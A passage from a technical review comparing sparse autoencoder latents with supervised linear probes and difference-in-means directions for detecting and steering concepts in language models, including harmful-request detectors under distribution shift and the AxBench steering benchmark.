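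Transcoders were clearly better than neurons at representing specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security", on Gemma 3 4B. For 75.6% of the phrases, the text that most activated the chosen latent contained the phrase. The figure for neurons was 0%, even though they also detected the phrases with high AUROCs. A good detector on a labelled dataset can therefore respond mainly to something else in ordinary text.

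### Better dictionaries

Newer SAE designs have not clearly improved sparse probing. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend that wasn't statistically significant. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) compares trained latents with raw singular coordinates, which come from a standard matrix decomposition. When labels were used to pick the best candidate of each kind, the raw coordinates scored higher in all 18 settings, by 0.0002 to 0.18 AUROC. The settings were nine model-task pairs, each at two sparsity levels, so they weren't 18 independent tests.

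*Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports that an SAE toxicity classifier kept about 99% of its performance when its developers used only a tenth of the labelled data to find the relevant latents. This suggests that SAE classifiers need few labels, but it compares the classifier only with itself. The scarce-data tests on Gemma suggest that an ordinary probe might lose just as little.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues trace the problem to the second premise. On artificial data, they tested combinations of features that had never occurred together in training. A sparse method given the true directions classified about 97% of these examples correctly, even with 10,000 features. This method searches for the best sparse combination of directions for each activation, whereas an SAE computes its latents in one step. Applying the same search to an SAE's learned directions barely helped, because many of those directions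 were wrong. When the researchers learned the directions with an older technique, the search scored 0.92 against 0.83 for linear probes with up to 500 features, but did worse than the probes with more.

They also tried the older technique on Gemma-2-2B, using eight text classification datasets. It averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for SAE latents. A better dictionary can remove the SAE's disadvantage on real activations, but the gain over a linear probe was only 0.2 points. The experiment didn't vary the number of labels, so we don't know whether a better dictionary would also reduce the number of labels needed.

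## Distribution shift: when fitting the labels teaches the wrong feature

A supervised method can learn the wrong feature even when its labels are correct. It learns whatever predicts the label in its training data, which may be a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the target there but not elsewhere. The shortcut stops working after a distribution shift, when the method is applied to data that differ from its training data. A label-free method can't learn a shortcut from labels it doesn't use, so in theory it should have its biggest advantage under distribution shift.

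### A shortcut that wins in training

Suppose a researcher trains a detector for harmful requests on one harmful dataset and one harmless dataset. Most of the harmful requests are commands and most of the harmless ones are questions, so the form of a request matches its label 95% of the time. In use, people phrase both harmful and harmless requests as commands and as questions, and form matches the label only 50% of the time. The model also has a feature for harmful intent, which matches the label 84% of the time both in training and in use.

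| Feature | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|
| Command or question | 95% | 50% |
| Harmful intent | 84% | 84% |

A method that keeps the more accurate feature chooses the shortcut, which is 11 points more accurate than harmful intent in training but 34 points less accurate in use. A probe that reads both features does no better. If their errors are independent, the best weight for each feature is the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 for the shortcut and ln(0.84/0.16) ≈ 1.7 for harmful intent. Because the shortcut has the larger weight, it decides the answer whenever the two features disagree, so the probe always gives the shortcut's answer. More training data of the same kind would not change this.

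An SAE could avoid the problem if three premises hold:

1. The model has a feature for the target that works the same way after the shift.
2. The SAE finds this feature and gives it a latent separate from the shortcut's.
3. The researcher can pick out the right latent.

However, researchers usually pick latents with the same training labels, so they select the shortcut's latent again. With 100 labelled examples, this happens about 99% of the time. Choosing by description avoids this, since a person who reads "commands" and "harmful intent" knows which one to keep, but it requires good descriptions. Labels from the new setting would also help. With just 20 of them, researchers would select the latent for harmful intent about 99% of the time, but they could also use those labels to improve an ordinary probe.

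Sparsity can make a shortcut more harmful. Suppose the model has five features for harmful intent, each right 84% of the time with independent errors. A probe that reads all five and the shortcut, with the best weights for the training data, is about 99% accurate in training and 91% in use. The drop is small because the shortcut changes the probe's answer only when the five features split three to two. A probe limited to one latent ends up using the shortcut and is 50% accurate in use.

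### Harmful intent under new jailbreaks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE probes generalize better than linear probes to new kinds of prompts. They used the probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect users who wanted help with something harmful, whether or not the model would comply.

To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get a model to ignore its safety training. They also added instructions that made a harmful-looking prompt harmless, such as a request to count its words. The shifted test used different datasets, jailbreaks and harmless instructions from the training data:

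| | Training | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), a benchmark of prompts that models wrongly refuse, and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Four, including a role play and a nonsense suffix found by computer search | Two others |
| Harmless instructions | Count the words; ignore one item in a list | Repeat the text in capitals; list synonyms |
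| Examples | 4,046 | 3,850 |

A linear probe on layer 20 had an AUROC of 1.0 on new examples from the training distribution and 0.999 on the shifted test set. Single latents did much worse and could not fit the training set. Probes with about 20 latents fit the training set and were nearly perfect on new examples from the same distribution, but after the shift they were distinctly worse than the linear probe, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

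One possible reason was that the SAEs had not trained on the model's own conversations. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. On familiar prompts, it scored about 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations, and on shifted prompts it scored 0.048 lower. The SAE had therefore discarded information that made little difference on familiar prompts but a larger one on shifted prompts.

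The test could not have shown a clear win for SAEs, because the linear probe left almost no room for improvement. SAEs had also helped the linear probe by exposing flaws in its training data. While inspecting the latents that best separated the two training datasets, the researchers noticed one for question marks and realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the main experiment. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned these shortcuts and done worse. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without an SAE, by looking at the ordinary texts that most activated a linear probe.

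Smith and colleagues offer four explanations for the SAEs' result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even in the model's own representations. The SAE may learn the relevant concepts badly, or miss some of them entirely. Or it may represent shortcuts just as well as the real signal, so that making a probe sparse doesn't favor the signal. They suspect a mixture of these. The gain from chat data suggests that the SAE's training was partly responsible, but doesn't rule out the other explanations.

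The team decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority. Smith and colleagues say the probing results alone would not have led to this decision, but other groups had reported disappointing results for SAEs in probing, steering and unlearning. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour and finding flaws in datasets.

### Probes that learned the form of a request

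Probes for harmful requests often do much worse than DeepMind's. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset. The probes were over 98% accurate on similar prompts, but 0 to 43% accurate on harmful prompts from two other datasets.

These figures may exaggerate the failure because they measure how many harmful prompts score above a threshold set in training. If a shift lowers the scores of all prompts equally, accuracy can fall to zero even though harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones. AUROC, which Smith and colleagues reported, would not change in that case.

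A second experiment is better evidence of a shortcut. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts but keep their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". For Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca classified only 20.6% of these rewritten prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o paraphrased them to change their form, the figure rose to 96.0%. The probe had largely learned how harmful requests are phrased. Its training set was far narrower than that of DeepMind's probe and included no harmless prompts that looked harmful.

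Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the problem on about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so any feature that identified the dataset also predicted the label. Fomin trained probes on all the datasets but one, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. Linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 on held-out examples from datasets seen in training, but 0.912 on unseen datasets. SAE probes, which read an earlier layer, had an AUROC of only 0.838 on unseen datasets.

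The latents also contained shortcuts. To find them, Fomin left one dataset at a time out of the training data and measured the fraction of each latent's classifier weight that remained, or its retention. If a weight fell from 2 to 0.4 without a particular dataset, the latent's retention was 0.2. Among the 50 latents with the largest weights, 28% had a retention below 0.5 on Llama 3.1 8B and 44% did on Gemma 3 27B. The share on Llama ranged from 14% to 56% depending on the cutoff.

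Removing these latents barely changed performance. AUROC fell by 0.1 points on Llama, and accuracy rose by 0.7 points on Gemma. Other latents carried similar information and compensated for the loss. Deleting a few obvious shortcuts may therefore do little to solve the problem.

Which method did better also depended on the model. On Gemma 3 27B, SAE probes averaged 76.2% accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 68.3% for linear probes. On Llama 3.3 70B, SAE probes had slightly lower average accuracy than linear probes but detected every attack in InjecAgent, a dataset of malicious instructions hidden in the output of software tools. A linear probe on the same layer detected 28.7%. Label-free features can therefore do better under distribution shift, but a user would need labelled data from the new setting to know in advance whether they will.

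### Better ways to use the labels

Some failures under distribution shift come from how a probe combines information across a text, rather than from shortcuts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks did badly on long prompts when trained on short ones. This can happen when a probe averages its scores over all tokens. If ten tokens score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.1 in a text of 100 tokens but 0.001 in a text of 10,000. Taking the highest score instead gives 1 in both cases.

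Kramár and colleagues built probes on this principle, each combining the highest scores from several learned directions. These probes improved results on long prompts without training on them, which would have cost more than ten times as much. Good results across other shifts also required varied training data, and jailbreaks remained a problem. Google has deployed probes informed by this work in Gemini, so at least one developer dealt with distribution shift by improving supervised probes.

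Another option is to ask the model about the target before reading its activations. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, tested this on GPT-4o. They trained probes for harassment and violence on English text and tested them on other languages, and did the same for chat and other text. In two of the four cases, SAE probes generalized worse than ordinary probes that scored the same on familiar data. Probes that read the activations after a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" generalized at least as well as ordinary probes in all four.

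The question can help even if it doesn't name the target. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) added an instruction to classify the user's request and tested the probes on unfamiliar datasets. On Llama 3.1 8B, asking for "malicious" or "benign" raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points, and asking for the meaningless labels "A" or "B" raised it by 3.6. Adding an irrelevant fact instead made no difference. The gains were similar on Gemma 4 12B but small on Qwen 3.5 9B, where the probes were already close to the maximum.

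### Good latents that selection misses

Harmful requests can share words and phrasing from one dataset to the next. Whether a question can be answered is a more abstract target, and it looks very different across settings. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied this target in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, using the chat version of Gemma 2 and SAEs with about 131,000 latents. They selected latents and trained linear probes on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions that the passage may or may not answer. On new SQuAD examples, the best single latents reached about 0.8 accuracy and linear probes about 0.9.

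They then tried both on four other kinds of question. The results below are for layer 31:

| New test | What makes a question unanswerable | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IDK | The passage lacks the answer | A few latents matched the linear probe |
| BoolQ | The passage doesn't settle a yes-or-no question | Latents did badly |
| Equations | A variable has no value | Several latents and the linear probe did well |
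| Celebrities | The person isn't famous, so the model can't know their age | A few latents did well; the linear probe did badly |

On the celebrity questions, a label-free feature beat the supervised one, but a user choosing by SQuAD accuracy would not have known which of the top latents to keep. Both methods were generally worse at layer 20, and selecting and training on BoolQ made many of the results much worse.

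Heindrich and colleagues then searched layer 20 directly for latents that worked on the new tests. They found good ones for BoolQ, equations and celebrities, but these were not the latents selected using SQuAD. Combining several of the top SQuAD latents raised accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other tests the combinations did no better than the best single latent.

This failure may come from the SAE's latents as well as from how they were selected. The SAE may have split answerability into several narrower concepts, so that a latent that detects missing variables in equations is useless for passages. No selection method could then find one latent for all of them. Some of the latents may also have scored well by luck. To show that a general latent exists, researchers would have to find one that works on several datasets and then test it on another.

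### Shifted images

The most favourable claim for SAEs under distribution shift comes from computer vision. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, used image encoders, networks that convert a picture into a vector. They trained SAEs on these vectors for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. They then trained one linear classifier on the SAE's latents and another on the original vectors, using ImageNet's labels for both. The tests covered the same categories in other kinds of picture. The table shows accuracy for two encoders, DINOv2 and CLIP:

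| Test images | DINOv2 | DINOv2 with SAE | CLIP | CLIP with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (no shift) | 83.23% | 83.84% | 79.67% | 81.85% |
| New photographs | 75.00% | 75.46% | 70.16% | 72.54% |
| Sketches | 62.18% | 63.38% | 53.50% | 53.83% |
| Photographs chosen to be hard | 58.19% | 61.83% | 42.07% | 39.56% |
| Art and cartoons | 75.15% | 66.31% | 57.54% | 55.77% |

Olson and colleagues conclude that SAE features do better than the original vectors on shifted data. With DINOv2, the features do better on three of the four shifted tests, gaining 3.6 points on the hard photographs, but they lose 8.8 points on art and cartoons, so the average over the four tests falls by 0.9 points. With CLIP, the average falls by 0.4 points. With a third encoder, ResNet, the SAE makes every result worse.

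Some of the gains may also have little to do with distribution shift, since the SAE improved accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs too. Olson and colleagues used the same training settings for both classifiers and note that more tuning might have improved the one trained on the original vectors. But sparsity did seem to matter, because an SAE trained without a sparsity penalty gave about the same results as the original vectors.

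### Concepts that occur together

In real datasets, researchers rarely know how strongly a shortcut correlates with the target. To control this correlation, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (*From Isolation to Entanglement*, 2025) generated about 380,000 sentences that varied in sentiment, subject area, tense and voice (active or passive). They made positive sentiment and science occur together more and more often in the training data. Then, in two small open models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, they measured how closely each method's best feature for a concept correlated with that concept.

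Linear probes were the best method by a wide margin until the correlation between the two concepts reached 0.9. Their scores stayed level up to a correlation of 0.5, then began to fall, and dropped sharply from 0.9. If two yes-or-no features are each present half the time, a correlation of 0.9 means they agree in 95% of cases, as the shortcut and the label did in the earlier example. Probes still worked well despite fairly strong shortcuts here, partly because sentiment was clear from the text. In the earlier example, the real feature was wrong 16% of the time, which made a probe more likely to rely on the shortcut.

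One label-free method, the SSAE, kept a steady score even when the two concepts always occurred together. An SSAE is an SAE trained on the differences between the activations of paired texts in which some concepts change. Training one requires suitable pairs, but nobody has to identify which concepts changed. The SSAE scored well below the probes over most of the range and had an advantage only when the concepts almost always occurred together. The measure also favoured all the SAEs, because it used correct labels to find the best latent for each concept.

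Ordinary SAEs can learn misleading associations from their unlabelled training data. If two features often occur together, an SAE can use fewer latents by merging them. For example, a latent for words beginning with S may come to cover only short words beginning with S. In *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) tried to break up such associations by replacing a random 30% of the tokens with an ellipsis during SAE training. On eight shifted datasets, this raised the average AUROC of SAE probes by about 1.5 points on Pythia-160M and 2.4 on Gemma-2-2B. Linear probes on the original activations still did better.

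### New combinations of known concepts

A distribution shift can also consist of familiar concepts in unfamiliar combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that linear probes are bound to have trouble with these if the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The earlier example of three concepts in two dimensions shows why. Let their strengths be *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃, each between 0 and 1, and their directions

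*d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), *d*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The activation is *h* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃, and the task is to tell whether *z*₁ is above 0.5. In the training data, the first concept occurs only with the second, and the second also occurs with the third. The probe *w* = (1, 0.58) has a dot product of 1 with *d*₁, 0 with *d*₂ and −1 with *d*₃, so its score is

*w·h* = *z*₁ − *z*₃.

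This probe classifies every training example correctly with a threshold of 0.5. When the first two concepts occur together, *z*₃ is 0 and the score equals *z*₁. When the second and third occur together, *z*₁ is 0 and the score is never positive.

When the first and third concepts occur together for the first time, with *z*₁ = 0.9 and *z*₃ = 0.6, the score is 0.3 and the probe wrongly classifies the example as negative. If both strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the probe misses three-quarters of the positive cases. No training example could have revealed this error, because none contained both concepts.

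Sparse coding, which searches for the few directions that best account for each activation, can solve the problem. If the three directions are known and at most two concepts are present, the only strengths that fit the activation (0.6, −0.52) are 0.9 for the first concept and 0.6 for the third. The method gets *z*₁ right even though the combination is new.

SAEs were designed to exploit sparsity in this way, but they failed to do so on Barin-Pacela and colleagues' artificial data because they learned the wrong directions. More training data did not help.

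It is unclear whether this applies to language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested real activations only on familiar kinds of text, because no public benchmark holds out particular combinations of concepts. A large model may also represent the most important concepts in nearly separate directions, in which case a linear probe would have much less trouble than in the example.

### The premise that fails most often

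The argument for label-free directions most often fails at its second premise, that the SAE has a separate and complete latent for the target. In the DeepMind test, single latents could not fit even the training labels, so a better way of choosing latents would not have helped. On artificial data, many of the SAE's directions were wrong. Even an accurate latent can be too narrow, like the one that detected "living room" only in English.

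Latent selection is the next most common problem, and a better SAE would not solve it. A shortcut in the training labels can mislead researchers as long as they use those labels to choose latents. The model's representation seems to be a smaller obstacle, at least for harmful intent, since a linear probe trained on varied and carefully cleaned data could detect that intent almost perfectly under new jailbreaks.

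So when the target is known, the first remedy to try is more varied labelled data, including examples where the suspected shortcut appears without the target, or the target without the shortcut. Label-free methods are more likely to beat supervised ones when such examples are almost impossible to collect, as when two concepts nearly always occur together or no dataset contains a rare trigger.

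## Detecting a concept and controlling it

Most of the experiments on sparsity and distribution shift tested whether a method could detect a concept, and supervised probes usually won. The ranking can reverse when the task is steering. In AxBench, linear probes steered worse than SAE latents. A likely reason is that the direction that best detects a concept often differs from the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. Bad labels can't explain the result, because the same probes were excellent detectors.

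### Reading a signal and changing it

Suppose an activation has two numbers and depends on two things, the strength *s* of a concept and the strength *n* of an unrelated feature:

*x* = *s*(1, 0) + *n*(1, 1) = (*s* + *n*, *n*).

The first number mixes the two strengths, so a probe for the concept has to subtract the second number from it. The probe's direction is (1, −1), and its score is exactly *s*. The second number contains no information about the concept, but the probe needs it to cancel *n*.

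Adding the probe's direction to the activation changes both strengths, because

(1, −1) = 2(1, 0) − (1, 1).

The edit raises *s* by 2 and lowers *n* by 1. If *s* is 1 and *n* is 3, the activation (4, 3) becomes (5, 2), which is the activation for *s* = 3 and *n* = 2. The probe's score rises from 1 to 3 but does not reflect the change in *n*.

Difference in means avoids this side effect if the two strengths are independent. Suppose *s* is 1 in the positive examples and 0 in the negative ones. Because of independence, *n* has the same average in both groups, so it cancels and the difference is (1, 0). Adding this vector changes only *s*. If *n* averages 0.5 higher in the positive examples, the difference is (1.5, 0.5), and adding it also raises *n* by 0.5.

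The example follows one in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), where *n* could be a heartbeat that contaminates a recording of brain activity. The paper distinguishes a filter, which extracts a signal from the data, from a pattern, which shows where in the data the signal appears. A surgeon who used a filter to decide where to cut might remove tissue unrelated to the brain function in question.

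For linear methods, multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix of the data gives the pattern. If *s* and *n* are independent and each has variance 1, the covariance matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying it by the filter (1, −1) gives (1, 0), the same direction as difference in means.

How badly a filter works as a steering vector depends on which features the later layers use. They use many at once, and writing a fluent sentence might depend on *n*. If they used only the probe's score, adding (1, −1) would be the most effective edit of its length.

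### How far apart the two directions are

In language models, a probe's direction can differ greatly from its pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the two for 150 probes covering 25 tasks. Their median cosine similarity was only 0.30 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 on Qwen 2.5 7B. The patterns almost coincided with the difference in means, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99.

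Other probes come much closer to difference in means. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports average similarities of 0.98 and 0.99 for compassion on two models. For honesty, it reports 0.94 on one model and 0.80 on the other, where the honest and dishonest examples overlapped more. Training settings may matter too. With balanced classes and *w* starting at zero, the first training step moves *w* along the difference in means, so a probe that stops training early or has a strong weight penalty stays close to that direction.

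Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the consequences for steering. They built a series of directions that runs from filter to pattern:

*w* = (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ Δ,

where Δ is the difference in means, Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class, and *I* is the identity matrix. In the two-number example, if only *n* varies within a class and its variance is 1, *w* is proportional to (1 + λ, −1). This is (1, −1) when λ is close to 0 and (2, −1) when λ is 1, and it approaches the direction (1, 0) as λ grows.

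Larger edits usually change more than the target, so Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at the same side effect, measured as the change in the model's predictions on neutral sentences. They tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to difference in means than the best probe was. When they repeated the test at ten layers, the steering direction was at least as close as the probe in 59 of 60 cases.

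For sentiment, however, a direction between the filter and the pattern steered 27 to 56% more strongly than difference in means, though this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), results on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, improved steadily from the filter to the pattern.

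Sadeghi and Becker use the same labels for every direction in their series. A label-free method may therefore beat a probe at steering because the probe uses the labels poorly, so the method should also have to beat difference in means.

### Both tasks in AxBench

AxBench includes that comparison. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive. The detection test used about 72 further texts per concept, some of which contained a related word in a different sense, so a method couldn't succeed just by looking for that word.

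In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while an edit pushed it towards the concept. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept (*C*), following the instruction (*I*) and fluency (*F*). The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*),

or 0 if any rating is 0. An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, while one that repeats the name of the concept and ignores the instruction scores 0. The table shows averages over the four layers:

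| Method | Source of the direction or edit | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A prompt about the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Training on positive examples | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Joint training for detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Labelled examples | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by description | Unlabelled text | 0.695 | 0.165 |
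| SAE latent, chosen by labelled score | Unlabelled text, then labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Labelled examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The SAE latents steered better than the linear probes at all four layers. But difference in means, which used the same labels as the probes, did better than both, and LoRA scored nearly four times as high as the SAE. The label-free method beat one supervised method and lost to several others. Prompting did best and needed only the name of the concept, but it had an advantage because the Gemma models had been trained to follow instructions.

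The SAE beat the probes, but both methods steered poorly. An answer that gets at least 1 on every rating scores at least 1 overall, so the SAE's average of 0.165 means at most 16.5% of SAE-steered answers met that standard, compared with at most 9.8% for the probes. Concept by concept, the probes had a win rate of 43% against the SAE, counting ties as half a win.

### Why an SAE latent can steer better than a probe

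An SAE's encoder has directions for reading, and its decoder has separate directions for writing. In the two-number example, an ideal encoder would use the filters (1, −1) and (0, 1) to recover *s* and *n*, and an ideal decoder would use the patterns (1, 0) and (1, 1) to rebuild the activation. Steering uses only the decoder, which has learned directions that occur in the activations. A probe has only one direction, which is trained for reading. Jørgensen and Hansen also cite Haufe and colleagues as a reason to steer with decoder directions.

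The AxBench ranking fits this explanation, since difference in means and the SAE decoder are closer to patterns than the probe is, and both did better. But it doesn't prove the explanation, because the methods differ in other ways. PCA's low steering score (0.105) suggests that a pattern can also belong to the wrong concept.

The separation also helps explain why labels improved SAE detection so much without improving steering. Wu and colleagues chose latents by AUROC, which measures how well the encoder distinguishes positive from negative texts, not how the decoder's direction affects the output. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found, across several methods and tasks, that the latents most strongly associated statistically with a behaviour were not the best set for steering it.

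### Training a direction for both tasks

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1 to find one direction that can do both jobs. It scores each activation with ReLU(*h·w*). During training, the method takes the average *m* of the *k* highest scores in a text and adds *m·w* to every activation. It then adjusts *w* to minimise

−log *P*(response) + λ × (sum of the scores outside the top *k*).

The first term rewards a direction that makes the model more likely to write a response containing the concept. The second keeps the direction from being active on most tokens. A linear probe's loss has no term like the first, because training a probe never involves using its direction to edit the model's activations.

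ReFT-r1 detected concepts about as well as a probe and steered more than five times as well. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, its steering score was 0.633, almost the same as LoRA's 0.637, although it learned only one direction. The gap was wider at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, where ReFT-r1 scored 0.401 and LoRA scored 0.580. LoReFT, which uses the same training objective as LoRA but learns a low-rank edit to activations, averaged 0.741, higher than LoRA's average. Poor steering by a probe or an SAE is therefore not evidence that activation edits are inherently weaker than weight changes.

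However, training on responses was not enough for good steering. Wu and colleagues also trained a single vector to make positive responses more likely, without ReFT-r1's detection scores, and it steered worst of all, at 0.026. One possible reason is that training set this vector's length as well as its direction before the test multiplied it by various strengths, whereas the other directions all had length 1.

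Results for ReFT-r1 also show that small errors in a direction can matter more for steering than for detection. Wu and colleagues trained a network to predict a concept's ReFT-r1 direction from its description. For new concepts at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the predicted directions detected concepts almost as well as directions trained in the usual way (AUROC of 0.965 versus 0.966), but their steering score was much lower (0.466 versus 0.630).

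Sadeghi and Becker found a similar tendency when they transferred directions between models using a linear map fitted to neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the receiving model's above-chance performance. Difference in means kept a smaller share of its steering effect in 11 of 12 model pairs, though the results for most pairs were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

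### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

If a latent's activity is a poor guide to its effect, a researcher can measure the effect directly. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, do this without labelled examples. They first multiply a latent's decoder direction by the matrix that converts activations into token scores, after a normalisation step. This gives a list of the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. They then compute two scores:

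- The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that are also on the list.
- The output score measures whether amplifying the latent makes a listed token likely. The researchers amplify it after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that the model now ranks highest. If this token has probability *p* and rank *r* in a vocabulary of *V* tokens, the score is about (1 − *r*/*V*)*p*.

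A latent for "primary" in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Amplifying it moderately had no clear effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by a suitable amount made the model write a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

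Few latents scored highly on both measures. High input scores were typical of the first half of the model, and high output scores were typical of the last third. So a latent in an early layer may be an excellent detector because it responds to a particular word, while a latent that makes the model write a word may be active before that word appears.

Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B, dropping latents with low output scores. The last three rows show the earlier AxBench results:

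| Latents or method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| SAE in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| LoRA in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Arad and colleagues describe the filter as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. But their SAE scores were much higher than those in AxBench even before filtering. They used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and probably different instructions.

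They also averaged each rating over a concept's five answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench scores each answer separately. Suppose one of two fluent answers expresses the concept but ignores the instruction, and the other follows the instruction but omits the concept. AxBench gives both answers 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency, for a score of 1.2. Averaging first can never lower a score, so it favours the new SAE results over the old LoRA ones. Within their own setup, the strictest filter improved steering by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

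The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the filter, while the LoRA and ReFT-r1 averages include all 500. The remaining concepts may be easier to steer by any method, especially if they correspond to particular words. A user who needs a concept that the filter removed still has no good latent for it. The output score is useful for deciding whether to trust a latent, but these results don't show that SAEs can match supervised methods on an arbitrary concept.

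### Interpretable latents and useful ones

An independent test supports the more modest claim. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs of varying design and sparsity on three small open models. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and measured steering as in AxBench. Selecting latents by output score raised the average steering score by 71 to 80%, depending on the model.

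The main question was whether SAEs with more interpretable latents also steer better. Interpretability was measured by having a language model describe each latent and then use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. Kendall's rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.30, on a scale from −1 to 1. If there are no ties, this means that the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and roughly zero or negative among the least sparse.

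The distinction between reading and writing would predict a weak relationship. The interpretability score measures whether someone can describe the inputs that activate a latent, so it concerns the encoder. A latent can have a simple, accurate description and still have little influence on the model's output.

Wang and colleagues also proposed choosing latents by how much they change the model's confidence. They amplified a latent and measured how much the average −log *p* over the most probable next tokens changed in either direction. Like the output score, this method requires no labelled examples. It measures the size of the latent's effect but doesn't test whether the effect matches the concept.

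| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

On these averages, the new criterion beat the output score by 13 to 41%, less than the 52.5% average gain that Wang and colleagues report as their main result. Even these figures may overstate the gain, because Wang and colleagues divided the latents into tiers by their change in confidence, tested groups of latents for steering, and kept the best group for each SAE. As in the previous study, the averages cover only the selected latents.

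After selection, an SAE's interpretability no longer predicted how much its steering had improved (the correlation was −0.07). Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that interpretability is irrelevant to the best steering latents. But they measured improvement as a percentage of each SAE's original score, so SAEs that had steered badly at first could gain more. Their result doesn't show whether interpretability predicts the final steering score.

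### Latents matched to Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen report the most favourable result for SAE steering, with scores close to LoRA's on Gemma-2-9B. They suspected, as Wu and colleagues had suggested, that the automatic descriptions were part of the problem in AxBench, so they replaced them using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions with topics such as "baseball".

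They counted a latent as predicting a tag for a post if the latent was active on more than a threshold fraction of the post's tokens. They scored every pair of latent and tag with a version of F1 that allows fair comparison of common and rare tags. After discarding tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with output scores below 0.001, they kept the 50 best remaining pairs. They thus used the tags both to select the latents and to name them, so only the SAE's training was label-free.

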